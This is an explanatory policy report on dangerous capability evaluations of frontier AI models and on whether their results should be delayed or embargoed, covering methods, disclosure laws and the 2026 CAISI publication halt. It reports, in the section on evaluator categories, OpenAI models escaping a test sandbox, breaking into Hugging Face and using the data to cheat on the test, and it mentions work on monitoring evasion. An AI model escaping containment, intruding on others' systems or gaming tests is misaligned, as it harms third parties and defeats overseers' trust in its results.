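# Should Dangerous Capability Evaluation Results Face Publication Delays or Embargoes?

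## What are dangerous capability evaluations, and what would it mean to delay their results?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or planning a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Private third-party evaluators and government bodies also run them, the main government bodies being the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, often just AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026). Many results reach the public in a model report (also called a system card or model card), the document a developer publishes about a model and its tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests as a key component of AI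 companies' own safety policies and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

A hospital's security team can learn about a threat from an evaluation result, but an attacker may learn from the same result which model to use. That is the basic reason to consider an embargo, a rule or agreement that nobody may publish a result before a stated date or event. Many countries have a similar rule for opinion polls, called a poll blackout, which forbids publishing them for a set period before an election. Poll blackouts are a useful comparison because they also delay the publication of true measurements, and there are decades of evidence about them from court rulings, leaks and measured effects.

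### What evaluators look for

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. By that definition, an impressive skill is not dangerous by itself, and the danger depends on who is using the model. For example, a model can explain uranium enrichment to anyone but cannot supply centrifuges, so the explanation helps a state with a nuclear programme far more than it helps a private person.

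*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists many things to test: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and "unconstrained autonomy". Developers use fewer headline categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to do the work of AI researchers and so speed up the development of its successors. OpenAI groups the tests by the danger level they help assess, "High" or "Critical".

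Loss of control, in which a model acts outside human direction, is not one of those three categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related question, whether the model can evade monitoring, in a separate chapter. The categories also overlap in practice, so a test of hacking skill can produce evidence about loss of control. According to CSIS, for example, OpenAI models in an internal cyber evaluation in July 2026 escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

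### How they test for it

The cheapest method is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored in a set way. For example, ExploitBench, which appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures how often a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and to compare across models, but a score means little until someone decides what level would be worrying. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a laboratory troubleshooting test on which science undergraduates score 60%. A score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, but a score above 60% is only weak evidence that it has that skill, so the developer has to test further.

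In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model and follow whatever looks promising, which can reveal things that a list of questions would miss. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led testing, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in an operating system kernel (the core of the system) and built working attacks on them.

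Neither method measures how much a model helps an actual person. To measure this "uplift", researchers run controlled trials in which they randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. In one group, 77 people could use frontier models with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the first group (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, against five (6.6%) in the second. The model users did somewhat better at most individual steps. A pooled estimate put their success on a typical task at about 1.4 times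 that of the other group, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with either no effect or a sizeable one.

Results differ for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 57 biology novices answered questions and wrote code, with no laboratory work. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that in digital testing of this kind, novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone. Whether a headline such as "AI helps novices with dangerous biology" is true therefore depends on which trial it refers to.

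Trials are also slow, and the results of small ones are easy to overinterpret. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published in February 2026, so even without an embargo, the public learned about mid-2025 models half a year late. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a quicker exercise in which participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using either Reflection's model Beam or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, though it acknowledges a small sample, a significant outlier and a lack of statistical significance. The exercise doesn't support that conclusion, because with so few participants it could easily have missed a real effect.

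### One cyber evaluation, from task to judgement

AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are controlled simulations of real networks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network, and the model's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 linked steps, including surveying the network, exploiting a weakness, stealing credentials, and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the test's scoring and setup. The 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, and the score rises as the model reaches each one. The model gets a common kit of hacking tools and a standard agent program that lets it run commands and read the output. It may use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

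In April 2026 AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on this range ten times. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three of the ten runs and was the first model to complete it. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

From those results, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also expected higher scores with a larger token budget, since the model was still improving when it reached the limit. The results were soon outdated, as AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model completed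 the range in six of ten attempts.

By December 2026 the institute had moved on to a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI judged that these results support OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

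A reader who knew only the "12 out of 12" result would miss some caveats that suggest it overstates the danger, and others that suggest the opposite. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a set-up error gave the model a head start, that no security team was watching, and that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports, because the models had done original security research of a kind the institute had not seen before.

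### The layers of a result

An evaluation result consists of several pieces of information, and an evaluator can release some and hold others back. The table lists seven, using the Astra tests as an example.

| Layer | What it holds | In the Astra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fact of the test | Who tested which model, for what, and when | AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for hacking ability from 10 to 13 November |
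| Risk judgement | The level of danger that the tester or developer infers | "Critical" for cyber capability |
| Scores | Success rates, times, costs | 12 of 12 runs, median 15.4 hours |
| Method | Tasks, number of runs, grading, which safeguards were on | A defended network with no planted way in, cyber safeguards off |
| Elicitation techniques | Prompts, tools, agent software and computing budget that draw out the capability | The exact set-up behind the successful runs |
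| Transcripts | The record of what the model did, step by step | The commands from a successful run |
| Specific weaknesses | Flaws that an attacker could use | The unknown flaws in a browser and a kernel |

The lower rows are roughly the ones an attacker could use directly. Scores can tell the public a good deal without revealing what those rows contain. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a third-party evaluation, reports results on a suite of attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" class. These results show how much the newer model improved without identifying any vulnerable product.

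An evaluator can also publish part of a layer and withhold the rest. For example, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues includes a sample bioweapons question with the pathogen, gene and protocol steps blacked out. Outsiders can still see the question's form and its difficulty (54th percentile), which is enough to judge how demanding the test is.

However, omitting some details misleads readers. McCaslin and colleagues note that some reports give results only for models with safeguards in place, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Publishing a score without saying whether safeguards were on can be worse than publishing no score.

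### Five disclosure policies

Suppose an evaluator confirms on 1 March that a model can break into a widely used hospital records program.

Under **immediate publication**, the evaluator publishes as soon as it has checked and written up the result. Publication may still come weeks after testing ends. For example, AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published on 1 December.

Under a **fixed embargo**, nobody may publish results before a set date or event, as with pre-election blackouts on opinion polls. The embargo lasts until then regardless of how alarming the results are or whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

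**Staged disclosure** means giving the results to some recipients before others, or giving everyone a less detailed version first. For example, the evaluator might send the complete results to the developer and UK AISI in March, publish a one-paragraph risk judgement in April and release the full report in June.

**Coordinated disclosure** also starts in private, but it differs from staging in the reason for choosing the first recipients. The evaluator tells the maker of the records program because the maker can repair it, and publishes after a deadline that both sides know from the start.

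**Indefinite withholding** has no date and no condition for release.

One evaluation can fall under several of these at once. The evaluator in the example could publish the risk judgement immediately, put the software flaw through coordinated disclosure and never release the transcripts. A label can also make a policy sound more open than it is. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many evaluation details with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this for sensitive material, with a public statement from the outside body. This is staged disclosure only if the details are later published. Otherwise, for the public, it is indefinite withholding, even though an outside body has seen the details. That may well be the right treatment for a weapons protocol, but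 it is a different policy from a delay.

Coordinated disclosure requires someone who can fix the problem, such as a browser developer who can patch a security flaw. A model's general skill at finding such flaws can't be patched in the same way. The nearest equivalent is for the model's developer to strengthen the safeguards around the model.

### Delaying the result and delaying the model

All five policies concern information about a model. Releasing the model is a separate decision, and developers and evaluators have published results both before and after release. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Its rules require safeguards for a model with that rating during development as well as at release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and AISI published the Zero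 Energy result about two weeks later.

Delaying a model's release limits who has access to its dangerous capabilities while defenders prepare, and publishing the evaluation results during that time lets defenders know what to prepare for. Once the model is released, withholding the results does not reduce access to those capabilities. Attackers can test the model themselves, and withholding the results most hurts people who have neither the time nor the skill to do so.

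Whether evaluation results come out before or after a model's release matters more for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run and test them, because a developer cannot recall the parameters once they are out. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July 2026, and AISI had noted that the model's weights were due for release at the end of that month. Even a two-week embargo would have delayed the assessment past the planned release, after which anyone with enough computing power could run the same kind of test and publish the results.

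## When are evaluation results published now, and who is required to publish them?

In 2026, the developer of a frontier model usually tests it, gives outside evaluators a few days with a near-final version, and then releases the model together with its model report. Outside evaluators may publish their own findings before, on or after the release date. California law requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their results no later than release, and New York and Illinois will require the same from January 2027. These laws apply only to developers, so they don't require outside evaluators, whether private groups or government institutes, to publish anything. CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations during 2026.

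### From testing to publication

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that developers usually give outside evaluators days rather than weeks to test a model. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Evaluators often can't examine a model's internal workings, only send it prompts and read its answers, and developers tell them little about how the model was built. Evaluators can easily miss a capability under those conditions, so a longer test after release may find capabilities that aren't in the model report.

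Evaluation results can be published before or after a model's release. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating before releasing the model, while AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after that model's release and 18 days after AISI's last test run.

AISI and Irregular published these models' success rates, which readers can compare with those of earlier models. The public information about the expert red-teaming is mostly a general description of the findings, which readers have to take on trust.

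Developers used to publish model reports late more often. In 2025 Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model, and xAI published one for Grok 4 about six weeks after release. In those weeks the public could use the models but could not read the developers' accounts of their dangerous capability tests. That September, California's legislature found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" and passed SB 53, which made reporting compulsory.

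### What the three state laws make public

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires a frontier developer to publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). Every frontier developer must report basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its own safety framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

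The deadline is firm, but the required document is fairly thin. Since the duty is to summarise results, a developer could probably comply without publishing any scores. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but not what they concluded.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than "dangerous capability" in the ordinary sense. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". AISI's tests, in which a model attacks a network by itself, are relevant, but a trial showing that a model makes human criminals much better at hacking may not be. A developer could argue that it had no duty to mention such a result.

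The revenue threshold leaves another gap. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains such a model must publish basic facts about it but does not have to publish evaluation results, even if it releases the weights. The exemption spares smaller companies a cost, but it is hard to defend on safety grounds because a developer cannot take back released weights.

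Deployment triggers the duty to publish. If someone gives an unchanged model better tools six months later and finds that it can do far more, the developer doesn't have to issue a new transparency report. A substantial modification does require a new report, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial.

Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety, or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and must keep the full text for five years. The law sets no end date for redactions, so the redacted text can stay hidden from the public indefinitely, even when the reason for withholding it, such as a software flaw, disappears within a month.

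The governor signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) follows California's almost word for word on the contents of the transparency report, the release-day deadline and the grounds for redaction. It differs in that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and may consider adding publication requirements by regulation. New York could therefore require developers to publish scores, or updates after release, without passing another law.

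Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as using the same core template as the other two. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires the summaries of results to be machine-readable, which should make developers easier to compare. Developers must summarise assessments carried out under their safety frameworks, but Illinois doesn't require them to have a framework until January 2028. For the first year, it will in effect rely on the frameworks that California and New York require.

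Illinois adds an annual independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, but doesn't have to test what the model can do. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer has published, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. An auditor could therefore notice if a company had redacted a result merely because it was embarrassing.

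Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state agency and the attorney general also get the redacted copy. Because audits are yearly, a bad redaction could be discovered long after the model's release, when the developer may already have replaced the model.

### Europe's fuller report to the regulator

In the European Union, by contrast, the regulator sees much more than the public does. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers.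 The rules took effect in August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission would begin enforcement.

Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), each signatory company gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, along with the tasks, the scoring and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are on with the risk from the model at full capability. The company also supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. These requirements go well beyond what the three states require developers to publish, and they give the office some means of checking how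 the company interprets its own scores.

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company hands over an interim report at once. The interim report has to explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and how the wider risk landscape has changed. It does not have to contain the evaluation results, so even the AI Office may not have them for up to three weeks after release.

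The public is entitled to much less. Signatories must publish a summarised version of a model's report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the Code sets no deadline. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but signatories may remove material that would weaken those safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. European readers will often get a release-day summary anyway, because California requires the largest developers to put one on their websites.

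The Code is stricter than the state laws about what happens after release. A company must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because of new tools, more computing power for the running model, or better evaluation methods. It must give the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. For its most capable models, it must provide an updated report at least every six months even without such a reason, with some exceptions. If outside researchers found a way to double a model's score on a hacking test, the AI Office might well receive a revised assessment, but Californians would have no right to one until the developer deployed something new.

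### What the states keep confidential

The three states also require private reports, mainly about models that developers use internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the developer choose the alternative schedule, but New York and Illinois must agree to it. These summaries are exempt from the states' public-records laws.

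California's legislators chose this secrecy. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries instead. There is a reasonable argument for that, since an unreleased model is not yet available to criminals and a description of it may reveal a company's plans. But it means outsiders can't judge the risk while the company is still deciding what to do with the model.

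| Rule | Start | Public gets | Only the regulator gets | Incident deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Summary of results by release | Internal-use summaries, normally quarterly | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Summary of results by release | Internal-use summaries, normally quarterly | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Summary of results by release, and a redacted audit report each year | Internal-use summaries, normally quarterly | 72 hours |
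| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement due a year later | Summary where necessary, with no set date | Full Model Report by release, or up to 15 business days later | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The incident deadlines in the last column are short, but they seldom apply to evaluation results. Under the state laws, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic harm that has actually occurred. It can also involve a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A very high score on a bioweapons test is not an incident, and no state rule requires a developer that gets such a score after release to tell the public or the regulator within days.

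Companies that break the publication rules can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one in New York and Illinois, and up to $1 million per violation in California. All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. For a company with billions in revenue, this ban may matter more than the fines, because it gives the attorney general a reason to examine a summary that leaves out the worst result.

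### What developers promise in their own frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores cover risk management as a whole, so they are a poor measure of openness. The paper also found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept a promise.

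Similar wording was still in the frameworks that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quoted in September 2026. Anthropic's framework provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI's, which dates from 2025, commits the company to work with third parties "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind's incorporates external evaluations "as appropriate". These clauses are about whether outside testing happens. If a developer decides that an outside test isn't appropriate in a given case, there is no outside result to publish or delay.

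The state laws make precise promises riskier for large developers, because they can be fined for failing to follow their own frameworks. A developer that promised to publish every outside result within 14 days could be fined for publishing on day 15, but it would be almost impossible to prove that a rival had broken a promise to share results "as appropriate". SB 53 doesn't remove this incentive to be vague. It lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of third parties, but not a timetable for publishing results.

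Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. A large developer that materially changes its framework must now publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Promises to inform governments matter less than they did, because the state laws and the European Code now require some private reporting whatever the framework contains.

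### Delays that already exist

Outside evaluators get access to unreleased models by agreement with the developer, and the agreement can affect what they publish and when. The January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues lists non-disclosure agreements among the legal safeguards that protect a developer's secrets. Sometimes the developer also reviews the evaluator's report before publication. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, which it said was not true of its other published reports. Readers can't tell whether such a review removed a dangerous detail, an unwelcome conclusion or nothing.

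Under the European Code, a developer that passes outside reports to the AI Office must let the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings", but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. An evaluator that has signed a strict confidentiality agreement therefore gains little. In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues set out the range of possible outcomes: no publication, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They argue for detailed reports that the developer has only a narrow right to redact.

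The public waits longest for results on models that a developer uses internally before releasing them. California's transparency report and the European Model Report are not due until release. A company might start using a new model for its own research in January and release it in September. If it assesses the risks of internal use and follows the default schedule, California will receive two or three confidential summaries in that time, but the public may learn nothing until September. A company can choose to disclose results sooner, as OpenAI did with the "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra.

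Outside evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies during this period. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face, but could not query the model involved. Since then, according to Charnock and colleagues, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which at Anthropic is to be ongoing. Such access would let evaluators see problems months before release, but their agreement with the company would still determine when they could tell the public.

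## What happened when the US government stopped publishing its model evaluations in 2026?

In June 2026, White House officials instructed CAISI to stop its public reports, which they could do because no law required it to publish its findings. The halt is a clear recent case of a government withholding dangerous capability results. But CAISI kept publishing assessments of Chinese models, so the halt was less complete than many accounts suggest.

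### What CAISI had published before

CAISI's public evaluations in the year before the halt compared Chinese models with American ones. In September 2025, CAISI found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model.

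CAISI published its last evaluation before the halt, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. It estimated that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. To check for errors in its set-up, the centre had reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores. It also explained how it had run the model and what computing budget it had allowed for several of the tests, which gave outsiders some basis for checking the result.

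Some accounts, such as The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), give a much larger number of published evaluations, at more than 40. But CAISI announced that figure on 5 May 2026 as the number of evaluations it had *completed*, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released. In the same announcement, which was about new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI said that developers often give it models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

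CAISI was almost certainly keeping most of its results from the public before anyone told it to stop publishing. The online news list of NIST, its parent agency, shows no separate report on an American model between June 2025, when the government renamed the centre CAISI, and the halt. CAISI's findings could also have reached the public through developers' own model reports, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

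### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". That process sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach it. The agencies are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order doesn't define "appropriate" or provide for telling the public.

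The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", meaning selected organisations that get the model early. The period ends when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though press accounts often describe it as 30 days before wider release. Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory licensing scheme.

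The order doesn't require CAISI to stop publishing or mention it by name. The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so it is hard to see how it would justify withholding a result about biological weapons. The 30-day limit applies to the government's early access to the model, and there is no limit on how long the government may withhold the results.

One reasonable argument for classifying the benchmark is that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Hickok (2026) accepts this point even while criticizing the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. But this is mainly an argument for hiding the test tasks, and it is much weaker for a score or an overall risk judgement. Hickok also objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, and that developers' staff without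 a security clearance may not learn how their own model did.

### The instruction to stop

The public learned of the halt a week later, on 9 June, from a Wall Street Journal report that cited unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says that administration officials, including White House National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, describes the same direction as an instruction to stop publishing. Whether it was a pause or a stop affects what kind of policy this was.

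According to the Journal, the direction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. To justify withholding evaluation reports on these grounds, officials would need to show that the reports, not just the models, give attackers something useful. The White House didn't address this in its public reply. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

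Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials believed it assigned a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. CAISI was due to continue testing models and working with other agencies, so the direction affected the public's access to information more than the government's.

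Three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department issued a directive to Anthropic that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and that its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. Outsiders couldn't judge whether the evidence supported the suspension because there was no CAISI report to read.

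### Two letters from Congress

The first protest came from Ted Budd, a senator from the president's own Republican party. In a letter of 26 June, he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it and CAISI to work together. He argued for openness mostly on the grounds of competition with China. He said that published findings help American researchers and developers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

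The order may not specify who decides what is appropriate to share with developers and researchers. Budd read it as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with them, but it gives the director "such a determination", which more naturally means the decision that a model counts as a covered frontier model.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was more confrontational. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August, he asked for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports and set a deadline of 1 September (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked about the centre's leadership. Collin Burns had lost the director's job in April after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned in July.

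Khanna's main complaint, however, was about censorship. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Citing press reports, Khanna wrote that CAISI had left such findings out of its latest evaluations of Chinese models. Budd and Khanna were both concerned about losing public information on Chinese models, though Khanna also asked about the wider halt. Neither specifically asked in his letter for CAISI's results on American models.

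### The lawsuit over the review framework

The government also kept the order's voluntary framework secret. On 4 August, the day after news that it was complete, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details. An unnamed official had told reporters that the framework was unclassified, but that things being unclassified didn't mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

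Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the framework with four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. In its complaint, it asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, and the criteria for giving or refusing access to models. It expressly left out the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The suit is separate from the CAISI halt and doesn't seek CAISI's evaluations. Protect Democracy argued that the information it requested could be out of date within weeks, because each new frontier model may go through the same secret process.

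The first release of records, in September, was 132 pages long. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest redacted. The two sides then reached an agreement on the case, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government still declined to produce the key documents at the end of October.

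Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government identified 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, in a letter of 30 October and withheld every page. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another seven-page record is a draft executive order, which the government cited as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 records are mostly emails telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The earliest is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before the rules were finished.

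The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1 of the Act, which protects classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified, unless someone classified it later or parts of it are classified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons. The framework might contain rules on when companies or agencies may publish evaluation results. If it does, nobody outside the process can read those rules.

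### Kimi K3 and the other exceptions

On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that this would let politicians alter or mute findings, while others thought it could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

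The statement about a halt in publishing was too broad. On 17 July, five weeks after news of the halt, CAISI released its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model from another Chinese developer. CAISI found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison did.

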